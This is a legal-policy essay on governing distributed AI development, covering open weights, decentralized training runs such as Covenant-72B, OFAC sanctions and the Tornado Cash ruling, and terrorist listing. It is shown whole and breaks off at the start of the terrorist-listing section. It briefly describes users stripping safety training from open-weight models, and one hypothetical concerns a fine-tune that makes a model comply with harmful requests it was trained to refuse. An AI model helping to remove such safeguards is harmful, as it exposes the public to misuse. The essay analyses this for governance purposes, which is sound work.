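# Legal tools for governing decentralized actors and their fit to distributed AI development

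## Who takes part in distributed AI development, and whom a law could address

Distributed AI development is the making and changing of AI models by people in different places, often without a common employer and sometimes without knowing one another's names. One person may download a published model, alter it and post the altered copy. A few dozen strangers may connect their computers over the internet to train a new model together. Governments have acted against other loosely organized networks by putting terrorist movements on official lists, prosecuting the programmers of cryptocurrency tools and making members of informal groups liable for the group's debts. Record companies have sued the makers of file-sharing software. All of these measures require someone who can receive an order, pay a judgment or go to prison. How many such people there are in distributed AI development, and how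 much they can still stop once an authority has found them, depends on technical facts that differ between a copied file and a shared training run.

### Legal persons, liability and states of mind

Courts and agencies act on legal persons, meaning human beings and organizations, such as companies and foundations, that can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. An AI model is not a legal person. Neither is a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in sync without a central record-keeper) or a smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain that runs automatically). But people create or run all of these, and a lawyer's first job is to find someone they can identify who has a home, a business or assets in a country whose courts have jurisdiction.

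That person may then face civil, criminal or administrative liability. In a civil case, an injured party, or sometimes a government, sues for compensation or for an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop something. US courts usually require the claimant to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction can mean prison, so prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In an administrative case, an agency applies a statute directly. It may fine a company, revoke a license or put a name on a list, and the person affected often gets a hearing before a judge only afterwards.

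Liability often depends on what the person knew and wanted. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states drew on, separates purpose (roughly what lawyers elsewhere call intent) from knowledge. Someone who posts a model so that buyers can defraud banks has the purpose of helping fraud. Someone who sells the same model and is practically certain that buyers will commit fraud, but does not care whether they do, has only knowledge. Recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial risk, is less blameworthy than knowledge. Negligence, the failure to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, is less blameworthy still. Strict liability applies regardless of the person's state of mind.

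These distinctions matter most for intermediaries, who rarely commit the harmful act themselves. To hold them liable, a claimant needs a rule of secondary liability, which makes one party legally responsible for a wrong that another committed. Such rules often require both knowledge and some form of help. "Knowledge" is ambiguous here, because the operator of a site with a million models surely knows that a few of them do harm but may not know which ones.

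### Open weights and fine-tuning

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them so that anyone can copy, run and change them. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change what it does, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) points out that low-rank adaptation lets an individual fine-tune a model on a single GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing) without any cloud company knowing.

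Hu and Rong say that within days of a release, users fine-tune the model, compress it, merge it with other models or strip out its safety training, and that the resulting variants circulate through sharing sites such as Hugging Face. The original publisher has no contract with most of the people involved and cannot recall the files. Hu and Rong cite a 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, who found that none of the usual safeguards for closed models (filters, use policies, central monitoring) gives reliable assurance once the weights are open.

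Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that people who copy a powerful model still need specialized hardware to run it for many users, and that authorities can intervene at the data centers where most of this hardware sits, since it is too expensive for most people. This argument holds for the largest models, but it is much weaker for a compressed model of 27 billion parameters (individual weights), which in Hu and Rong's example runs on a Mac Mini.

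### Distributed and decentralized training

Training a new model from scratch takes far more computing than fine-tuning, and it matters more who coordinates it. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which policy writers often blur. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a single run across several distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, partly because one site can rarely supply enough electricity. In decentralized training, many parties contribute the computers, and no central coordinator directs them.

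The first kind poses little difficulty for a legislator. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, argued in the 2025 Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies owned enough data centers to supply a frontier run, however many sites they spread it over. That is few enough for a regulator to contact each one. The article's title uses "decentralized" for what Kryś and colleagues call distributed. Heim and Pilz's one reservation was about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatically scored attempts at tasks. It needs less communication between chips, so it is easier to spread across small sites.

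Decentralized training is a matter of degree. Kryś and colleagues describe two kinds of center a training run may have: a server that all updates pass through, and an organization that assigns work and monitors the machines. A true peer-to-peer network would have neither. New computers would join without anyone's approval, and the others would check their work. In 2025 the three authors found no training system that was fully peer-to-peer, although some developers were aiming for that. Because "decentralized" in practice covers runs with a weak coordinator as well as runs with none, a lawyer will want to know which kind a given run is.

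Such runs are possible over ordinary internet connections because the participants communicate rarely. In conventional training, the chips exchange corrections to the weights after every batch of text. Training a model of 671 billion parameters that way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Under DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each participant instead trains a full copy of the model alone for a number of steps and then sends only the difference between its starting and ending weights. The network averages these differences, and every participant applies the average to the old weights, so all begin the next round from the same new model. DiLoCo's developers could run 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of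 quality. Compression further reduces the data sent. In *Covenant-72B*, the most ambitious open run so far to come with a full technical paper, participants sent only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each, and held back the remainder for later rounds. A round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. The method loses more quality as participants are added, and going from one to eight reduces quality about as much as giving up a third of the computing power.

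### How large the runs have become

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found in December 2025 that the computing power behind the largest decentralized projects had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020. That is roughly 20 times a year, compared with 5 times a year for frontier models. But the largest completed decentralized runs had still used about 1,000 times less computation than the biggest models at the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. If both growth rates held, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

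Epoch AI judged decentralized training unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, more because of money and hardware than engineering. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, could at its peak have carried out a 100-day training run of about 2×10²⁵ operations, similar to GPT-4's. A network as well equipped as Bitcoin's, with some $30 billion of machines, could train a frontier model of 2025. These comparisons suggest that decentralized training networks have room to grow between 30 and 3,000 times, but give little indication of whether anyone will pay for that growth.

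Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 5×10²³ operations, near the top of the range that Epoch AI had already found. On MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. Earlier runs of this type admitted only approved participants, but this one was permissionless, meaning that anyone who followed the software's rules could join without approval or an identity check.

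Others have since announced larger models. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reported a demonstration in May 2026 in which a developer at the project Chutes trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four internet-connected nodes. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes an early training run for a 100-billion-parameter model, at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. Parameter counts overstate the scale of both efforts, since a developer can demonstrate training on a huge model without training it for long. Orion-100B ran on 48 older A100 chips, while an average round of Covenant-72B used at least 135 of the much newer B200 chips.

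Where Orion-100B's hardware is located and how the model is divided matter more to a lawyer than its size. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* places the hardware in five data centers in the United States, where a single government could reach all of it, although Macrocosmos calls it "globally distributed". The design also splits the model into 16 stages, so each machine holds only a slice, whereas a participant in Covenant-72B held the whole model and could have kept it.

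### Who took part in Covenant-72B, and who steered it

Accounts of the run differ on the number of participants. Clark's *ImportAI 449* (2026) gives about 20, while TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* gives more than 70, working with "commodity GPUs" and home internet connections. *Covenant-72B*, the technical paper by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), explains both figures. The team capped each round at 20 contributions. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in a round and the system accepted 16.9 of the submissions. Over the whole run, at least 70 different IDs contributed. The paper treats this figure as a minimum because an ID on the blockchain can pass from one owner to another. But an ID does not reveal its owner's name, and one company could in principle have held several.

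According to the same paper, each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, which Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*, an unsigned blog post, prices at $240,000 to $320,000 in total. The participants were therefore not hobbyists. People who own or rent such machines have suppliers, invoices and electricity contracts. Regulators would need to find a few dozen small businesses or well-funded individuals, which is far easier than finding thousands of anonymous volunteers.

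Covenant AI, the startup behind the run, also directed it, writing the software and choosing the training data and settings. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, relied on a validator, a participant that tested whether each submission reduced the model's errors and chose which ones to include. The validator also compared each participant's progress on its assigned data with its progress on random data, to catch those who copied others. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, the validator with the most tokens at stake normally also kept the saved copies of the model that latecomers started from. When participants sped up their machines, the team shortened their time windows. When too few took part, as Lidin and colleagues recount, the team extended the training schedule. All submissions passed through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large US internet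 company.

Anyone could join the run, but a known company controlled it while it lasted. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups in decentralized training had raised about $145 million. Firms that raise venture capital have directors, bank accounts and registered addresses.

### Two gaps

Hu and Rong see far fewer people whom a law could address. They describe two ways in which a decentralized AI system can escape rules that depend on addressing a person. In the accountability gap, nobody can identify who is responsible. In the incapacitation gap, the responsible person is known but can no longer change the running system or switch it off. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a program for obscuring cryptocurrency payments that kept running after a court sent one of its founders to prison. Either gap alone, in their view, defeats governance by command. They trace both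 gaps through six layers: the weights, the training, the computing hardware, the software that turns a model into an agent, and the agent's identity and ownership. They argue that no single layer has to be fully decentralized, because partial decentralization at several layers adds up.

The distinction is useful because the two gaps call for different responses. Better tracing might close the first but would not help with the second. The claim that either gap is sufficient is too strong, however, because a court that cannot stop a program can still order its author to pay compensation, confiscate the earnings or impose a sentence, and the prospect of this may discourage other authors. Whether it is just to punish someone for a system they no longer control is a separate and serious question.

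Hu and Rong's remedy also depends on having someone to address. They want to build the rules into the technical protocols so that forbidden actions become impossible, and they describe this as addressing the people who build the infrastructure instead of those who operate on it. If rules can be addressed to those builders, a legislature can address them too, provided it does so before they give up control. Even Covenant-72B, which Hu and Rong place at the fully decentralized end of their training layer, had a coordinator with an office email address.

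### The break between Covenant AI and Bittensor

The Covenant-72B training run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for supplying AI work. Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task, token and owner, and Covenant AI operated three of them. If an accountability gap exists anywhere in AI training, it should exist on Bittensor, because builders and investors were drawn to the network by the promise that no single entity controlled it.

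On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving the network. "That promise is a lie," Dare wrote in a statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people jointly hold the keys that approve upgrades to the network, but Dare alleged that co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled all three and made changes whenever he liked. The statement also accused Steeves of suspending emissions (new tokens paid as rewards) to Covenant's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own community channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and timing token sales to cause harm.

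Steeves replied the next day, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that this had lowered their emissions just as any other holder's sale would. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily prevented Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called "genuine, honest criticism", but said he had later restored that power. He said he did not understand the charge about infrastructure, and he did not answer the larger claim that he controlled the three-person group.

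Both men had money at stake, so neither statement is neutral evidence. Within hours of the announcement, Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or $10 million, according to TAO Daily, an outlet that covers Bittensor. Another subnet owner, known as Fish, gave yet another account, in which Steeves built the first version of the training subnet himself and then gave Dare the owner key for free. If Fish is right, one person could hand control of a supposedly ownerless training network to another.

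How much power Steeves had is still disputed, but a court could find someone to address without settling that. It could look to a startup with a named founder, a co-founder of the network who could at least restrict another man's moderation powers, and a group of three who held the keys to every upgrade. A prosecutor or plaintiff would also have had two well-informed witnesses, each eager to describe the other's control, and such accounts are more useful to investigators than an organizational chart.

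However, the subnet outlasted its coordinator. TAO Daily reported that Steeves rebuilt it under the name Teutonic, with a model of one trillion parameters as the long-term target. Its first model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, came out of a 70-day contest in the summer of 2026, according to the model card. Participants took the current best model and tried to improve it with whatever data and hardware they chose. Their version replaced it if an automatic test showed a reliable gain, which happened 203 times. The final model has only 8.6 billion parameters, yet it averaged 62.3% across eleven benchmarks, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B. The card documents no safety training and does not identify the datasets. It names four authors, Steeves first, but a long chain of participants shaped the model, each with data of their own choosing, so it would be hard to tell which of them a rule that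 places duties on "the trainer" covers.

### Two test cases

Two hypothetical cases, built from these facts, show what a given legal tool can reach.

In the **shared fine-tune case**, a person known only by a screen name downloads an open-weights model and fine-tunes it on a home GPU until it readily does something harmful that its publisher had trained it to refuse. The person posts the result on a model-sharing site and accepts donations through a payment company. Thousands of people download it before anyone complains. Some upload copies elsewhere and others merge it into their own models, and the original publisher has never heard of any of the people involved.

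The **open training-run case** closely follows Covenant-72B. A startup writes software that lets anyone with suitable machines help train a large model. Participants register on a blockchain under IDs, and the network pays them in tokens for work that the validator accepts. About twenty contribute at a time. The startup chooses the data, runs the main validator, and at the end publishes the weights under a license that lets anyone use and change them. Only the harm is invented. Partway through the run, an authority concludes that the finished model will be dangerous, or that a criminal group is earning tokens from the run. In a harder version of the case, the startup dissolves halfway through and token holders vote on the settings.

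| Role | Shared fine-tune case | Open training-run case | What this party can stop, and what it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model publisher | The company that released the original weights | None, as the run starts from scratch | Its own future releases; not copies already in circulation |
| Fine-tuner | The pseudonymous poster | Anyone who adapts the finished model | Its own upload and later versions; not other people's copies |
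| Protocol author | Writers of general fine-tuning software | The startup's programmers | The next version of the software; the live version only if they hold its keys |
| Coordinator | None | The startup, through its data, settings and validator | The run itself, while it lasts; not the copies that participants hold |
| Compute contributor | The poster, with one GPU | About twenty participants at a time | Its own machines; newcomers fill the place of anyone who leaves |
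| Token issuer | None | The people who hold the network's upgrade keys | Rewards, if they can change the rules; not training that someone pays for by other means |
| Host | The sharing site, then other sites | The storage company, then a sharing site | Files and accounts on its own servers; not copies elsewhere |
| Payment processor | The company that handles donations | Exchanges that turn tokens into money | Income; not free copying or unpaid work |
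| Chip supplier | A shop that sold one GPU | Makers, sellers and renters of data-center chips | Future sales and current rentals; not chips already sold |
| End user | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Only their own use |

Both of Hu and Rong's gaps appear in mild form in the shared fine-tune case. The poster is hard to identify, though a sharing site may hold login records and a payment company usually knows whom it pays. Once identified, the poster can delete only one upload out of many. The publisher and the host are easy to find, but the publisher can do nothing about the copies, and the host can remove only those on its own servers.

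In the open training-run case, during the months that the run lasts, the startup can halt it, the storage company can interrupt it, and the holders of the upgrade keys may be able to cut off the pay. Once the weights are released, anyone can copy and fine-tune the model, and the startup has no more power over it than the publisher has in the other case. An authority that wants to prevent the harm, and not only punish it, therefore has to act while the model is unfinished and nobody can yet show what it will do.

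## Economic sanctions against software and the people behind it

Sanctions are among the quickest measures a government can take against someone abroad. Officials put a name on a list, and banks, web hosts and payment companies cut that person off without waiting for a trial. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that obscures payments and that Hu and Rong cite as something nobody can switch off. The Treasury withdrew the listing in 2025, after losing in court. The case is the closest precedent for sanctions against an AI model that nobody controls.

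### From a declared emergency to frozen property

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett's appeals court opinion on Tornado Cash, describes the process. The President first declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. An executive order then describes the conduct that can get someone listed. Treasury listed Tornado Cash under two orders by President Obama, one from 2015 against harmful cyber activity and one from 2016 against North Korea's weapons programs. Both also cover people who assist such conduct with money, goods, services or technology.

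The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then decides whom the order covers. It adds a named person, group or thing to a list, a step called designation. People and companies in the United States, and US citizens anywhere, must freeze, or "block", any property of the listed party that they hold, and they may not pay, supply or trade with that party. OFAC needs no conviction or judge's approval, and it rarely gives advance warning, because the target could use the time to move its money.

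Civil liability under IEEPA is strict, so a company that pays a listed person by mistake can owe a penalty of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Only a willful violation can lead to prison. A careful company refuses doubtful customers because it gains little from one more account and risks a large penalty.

A listed party can petition OFAC, the agency that listed it, for removal, and anyone affected can ask OFAC for a license for a particular transaction. A party can also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the judge does not retry the facts and asks only whether OFAC acted arbitrarily or without substantial evidence. Courts review OFAC's reading of the statute more strictly. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and that ruling helped the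 users of Tornado Cash five months later.

### Two limits in the statute

IEEPA lets the President block "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". OFAC must therefore identify a foreign person, something that counts as property, and that person's interest in it. "Any interest" includes interests far short of full ownership, but the President cannot use this power to block property in which only Americans have an interest.

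The second limit protects the exchange of ideas. Under the Berman amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, the President may not use IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute lists publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds as examples, and excludes material under certain export controls. In 2020 two federal courts relied on the amendment when they halted the government's restrictions on the video app TikTok. OFAC reads the amendment narrowly. Its regulations do not protect material unfinished at the time of the deal, substantial changes to existing material, or exports of software that falls under US export rules.

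### How Tornado Cash worked

Tornado Cash ran mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain on which every payment is public. Anyone who learns which address belongs to a person can read that person's payment history. Tornado Cash, a "mixer", hid the link between the address that paid money in and the address that took it out.

Each of its pools accepted only one amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), so nobody could match deposits to withdrawals by amount. The depositor's software generated a secret number and sent the pool a scrambled version of it with the money. To withdraw, the depositor supplied a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that they knew the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The pool then paid out to a new address. If a thousand people had each deposited 1 ether, an observer had one chance in a thousand of linking a withdrawal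 to the right depositor. Third parties called relayers paid the network fee for the user in return for a small cut, because paying it from an address known to be the user's would have identified them.

A group that included Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev published the smart contracts in 2019. At first the developers could change the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. After that, at least 20 contracts, including the pools, were immutable, so nobody could change or remove them. The developers then set up a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), a group whose token holders vote on decisions and which acts through smart contracts. Holders of its token, TORN, could vote on new projects and optional features but had no power over the pools. A separate contract that kept the register of relayers could still be changed. It charged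 relayers a fee and passed the money to token holders who had registered to vote.

### The 2022 listing and Treasury's reasons

On August 8, 2022, OFAC added the Tornado Cash website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address to its sanctions list. In November, it replaced that listing with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organized under its DAO.

According to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, the Treasury justified the sanctions by saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking group backed by North Korea's government. Willett called these concerns "undeniably legitimate" and reported that about 21% of North Korea's illicit cryptocurrency passed through mixers in 2019, and more than 65% in 2021. The money paid for nuclear and missile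 programs. However, OFAC never claimed that North Korea owned or controlled the software, only that its hackers had used it.

*zkMixer* (2025), which proposes a mixer with built-in checks against laundering, reports that more than 25% of Tornado Cash deposits had links to crime. That share is very high for a financial service, but it also suggests that much of the use was lawful. The six users who sued the Treasury had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida had donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared Russian hackers. Kevin Vitale had learned that someone had linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address.

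### The ruling in Van Loon

The trial court sided with the Treasury in August 2023. On November 26, 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed. The three judges based their decision on the meaning of "property" in the statute.

Willett reasoned from 1970s dictionaries and Supreme Court cases that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. After the ceremony, nobody could keep anyone out of the pools. Even while the sanctions listing was in force, the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

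The Treasury replied that its own regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". Willett rejected both arguments. He reasoned that a contract needs at least two parties, and an immutable smart contract has no second party who could accept or withdraw an offer. The trial court had compared the pools to a vending machine, but Willett distinguished them because a vending machine's owner can unplug it. He also held that a service involves human effort, whereas the pools were only a tool that people used. The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, but the fees that token holders received came through the relayer register, and the Treasury had not shown that any foreign holder had collected them.

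The ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list, whether it had an "interest" in the code, or whether OFAC may list contracts that someone can still change. Willett noted, however, that developers could disconnect such contracts to comply with sanctions. The law firm BCLP concludes that the reasoning would probably not protect a DAO with some control over its network. The Lazarus Group stayed on the list, so dealing in its money remained illegal wherever it was held.

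An awkward consequence is that OFAC can still reach a developer who keeps the power to fix a program or shut criminals out of it, but not the code of a developer who gives up that power. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires DAOs to use amendable contracts, and warns that this could expose the contracts to sanctions. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of uncontrollable technology falling outside the law, but left it to Congress to amend a statute older than the modern internet.

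The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on March 21, 2025, without conceding the legal point. It announced, "We have exercised our discretion" (WorldECR, *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge*, 2025), and cited "novel legal and policy issues". Semenov, whom OFAC had listed separately, stayed on the list. Blockhead (2025) reported that OFAC dropped the cyber label from his entry but kept the North Korea label. Storm was still awaiting trial on criminal charges, which raise different questions.

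### What happened to use of the mixer

Tornado Cash's pools kept running after the sanctions listing, but most people stopped using them. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared weekly activity on Ethereum before and after the listing, from January 2020 to December 2023. Average deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 a week and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of about 72%. The number of new depositing addresses fell from 297 a week to about 70. The price of the TORN token peaked the day before the announcement and fell 60% within days, so investors apparently had not expected the listing.

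Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, tracked the official contracts on three blockchains until June 2025. Transactions fell by more than 90% on each within a month. This is compatible with the New York study's result, which is an average over the sixteen months after the listing, when some activity returned. The fall was about as steep on the two blockchains with weaker ties to American companies, perhaps because the same wallet software serves all three. Cristodaro et al. saw no rebound after the delisting in March 2025, but their data cover only the first three months.

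The studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a fuller pool hides its users better. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances recovered and, in all but the 100-ether pool, averaged more after the listing than before. Their method accounts for part of this increase, because the earlier average includes the first months of 2020, when the pools were new. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. But their totals of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ether remained in June 2025, compared with a little over 200,000 before the listing. That fits better with the New York account, in which many users left but a good deal of money stayed or came back.

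*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) counted 487 addresses that deposited about $63 million into the mixer in the first eight weeks after the listing. Only 75 had deposited before. The others may have belonged to new users or to old users with new addresses.

The sanctions took effect mostly through the companies around the program. The main websites went offline, some exchanges refused money from the pools, and wallet makers disabled access or displayed warnings. Ethermine, the miner that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped handling them. Brownworth and colleagues also studied "builders", the businesses that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks, and found that the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose for a year after the listing. When the trial court upheld the sanctions in August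 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks began to leave such transactions out. Soon a single firm, Titan Builder, processed nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders still handled. Many builders had apparently been waiting for a judge to decide whether the sanctions applied to them.

Neither team had a similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison or could see how many users had moved to other tools. Foreigners could often use the pools legally, so the New York study measures cooperation with the sanctions, not obedience to the law. It also provides little evidence of whether the listing hurt North Korea, since a state hacking group has more reason than a private donor to tolerate a riskier and less convenient mixer.

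### Who paid for it

Lawful users had to choose between leaving money in the pools and asking OFAC for a license to take it out. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, suspended the developers' accounts and removed the project's repositories, although the Treasury had not complained about the publishing of code. In September 2022 OFAC said that Americans could still view and discuss the open-source code, and GitHub partly restored the repositories.

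The listing also created legal risk for people who had done nothing. Nobody can refuse an incoming cryptocurrency payment, so a prankster could put strangers in technical breach of the sanctions by sending them small sums from the mixer. *zkMixer* calls this "dusting". Willett observed that users might become liable without their knowledge or consent.

The users got a hearing only because they sued, and the ruling in their favor came more than two years after the listing. They had also argued that the listing violated their constitutional rights to free speech and due process, but the trial court rejected those claims and the users did not appeal them.

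A more recent listing shows how much faster sanctions work against an organization. On August 26, 2026, OFAC listed Autistici/Inventati, a volunteer collective in Italy, as a supporter of far-left terrorism (terrorist listings are subject to additional rules). The group had provided activists with email and web hosting since 2001. Reddick (2026), in *Italian tech collective Autistici/Inventati shuts down after US terrorist designation*, reports that it hosted about 16,000 email addresses, 1,500 websites and 10,000 blogs. Two days after the listing, its main web address stopped working. Autistici/Inventati's *Press Release* (2026) attributes this to the .org registry but notes that the registry had not publicly said it was acting on OFAC's orders. A European bank closed the group's account, according to the Washington Examiner's *Foreign anti-police tech group announces it’s shutting down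 over Trump sanctions*. Eleven days after the listing, the collective announced it would shut down.

The Tornado Cash pools survived 31 months on the sanctions list, while Autistici/Inventati, which had a registered association, a bank account and a domain name, gave up in less than two weeks. May First, a cooperative that also hosts websites for activists, objects that the government can isolate any organization in this way without presenting evidence or holding a trial. Coin Center, a US cryptocurrency policy group, does not call the sanctions improper but says they come close to the limits set by the Berman amendment and the First Amendment, because much of the alleged support consisted of communication and privacy services. No court had tested that argument before Autistici/Inventati closed, and a small volunteer group can rarely hold out long enough to get a ruling.

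### Copied weights and ownerless code

In the shared fine-tune case, OFAC can act only if there is a foreign interest. If the person behind the screen name is an American with only American donors, OFAC has nothing to block under IEEPA. If the poster is a foreigner who works with a criminal group already on the sanctions list, OFAC can list the poster too. The payment company would freeze the donations and a sharing site under US jurisdiction would close the account, but the thousands of people who have the model could keep running it.

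Whether OFAC could list the model itself depends partly on whether its weights count as property. Copied weights resemble the Tornado Cash pools in that no one can prevent people worldwide from using them. But a pool contract exists at one blockchain address, where no one can delete it, whereas the weights exist as thousands of separate files. Each copy looks like ordinary property because its holder can delete it, sell it or lock it away. However, the owner is usually the wrong person for OFAC's purposes. A copy on an American's computer belongs to that American, so OFAC would still have to show a foreign interest in it.

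Copyright might give a listed foreign developer a property interest in copies of its model. Many publishers release open weights under licenses that assume they own a copyright, and Judge Willett's opinion in *Van Loon* accepted that people can own copyrights. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because a training process produces the numbers, not a human author. If it does, OFAC could argue that the developer has an interest in every copy. *Van Loon* therefore protects copied weights less securely than it protects immutable contracts.

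The Berman amendment is probably the better defense. Someone who posts finished weights for free is sending information across borders, and the amendment covers information in any format. The government would answer that people use weights as a working tool, like software, and that OFAC's regulations exclude export-controlled software from the amendment's protection. But export controls generally do not apply to software that has been made available to the public, which favors the poster. The appeals court in *Van Loon* did not discuss the amendment. Even if the amendment covers the download, it would not cover donations to a listed poster, rented GPUs or custom fine-tuning for a listed client.

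Use of Tornado Cash fell by 72% after it was sanctioned, but use of a sanctioned AI model is unlikely to fall as much. The mixer hid each user among the others, so every user who left made it less useful to those who stayed. A downloaded model works equally well no matter how many other people use it.

### Listing a wallet, a foundation or a coordinator

Sanctions suit the open training-run case better, because a run needs a crowd, storage, pay and someone in charge. If the authority learns that a criminal group is earning tokens from the run, OFAC can list the group together with its wallets. OFAC already does this routinely. Its *Transnational Criminal Organizations Designations; Counter Terrorism Designation* (2026) includes about 50 cryptocurrency addresses as identifying details in the entry for Xinbi Guarantee, which the Treasury links to online scams. Because the entry names an organization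 and the addresses help identify it, the question that decided *Van Loon* hardly arises.

Listing a wallet makes it hard to turn the tokens into dollars, but the group can register again under a new ID within minutes. The listing would affect everyone else more. The startup accepts training work from participants it has never identified, and OFAC's definition of property includes services. If one of those participants is on the list, the startup and any American who shares in the run could violate sanctions without knowing it. To avoid that risk, the startup would have to check identities, and the run would no longer be permissionless. It would probably first lose lawful participants who value their privacy or live in countries that cautious companies avoid.

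A foundation that holds a network's funds or upgrade keys is a more effective target for sanctions if it is foreign. If it were sanctioned, exchanges would drop the network's token, and participants who rent expensive chips would have little reason to continue once their pay lost its value. *Van Loon* offers little protection to a network such as Bittensor, because whoever actually controls the upgrade keys can still change the system.

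Listing the startup would have the most immediate effect, again if it is foreign. Cloudflare, as an American company, would have to close the storage accounts through which every contribution passes, and the run would stop at least until someone rebuilt it elsewhere. The startup could hardly protect itself as the Tornado Cash developers did, by making the software immutable and giving up control of it. Covenant AI kept adjusting its run during training, and whoever makes such changes has a kind of control that no one had over the Tornado Cash pools. In the harder case, where token holders vote on the settings, the system can still be changed, but OFAC would have to persuade a court that the voters form an "entity", a question the Fifth Circuit left open.

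The President would also need an executive order that covers the target's conduct. The 2015 cyber order covers people who are responsible for harmful cyber activity or who assist it. A startup that pays a known hacking group could fall under it. A startup whose unfinished model looks dangerous probably would not, and the President would have to declare a new emergency or widen an existing order before OFAC could act. The Berman amendment is weakest as a defense while the model is unfinished, because OFAC does not apply it to material that is still being created. It becomes a much stronger defense once the startup publishes the finished weights.

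## Terrorist listing of networks without leaders

When a government puts a group on a terrorist list, it freezes the group's money and, depending on the list, makes it a crime to help the group, belong to it or even hold up a sign supporting it. The lists originally held armed organizations with commanders and treasurers. Since 2024 governments have added online networks and loose circles of militants who share little more than a name, so listing could conceivably be used against scattered AI developers too.

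### Three procedures

The United States has two main terrorist lists. Congress created the older one, the list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations, in 1996. To add a group, the Secretary of State must find that it is a foreign organization, that it engages in terrorist activity or keeps the ability and intent to do so, and that this threatens US nationals or national security. Immigration law defines "terrorist activity" to include hijackings, assassinations and attacks with bombs, firearms or biological and chemical weapons. A group can "engage" in it by inciting or planning such attacks.

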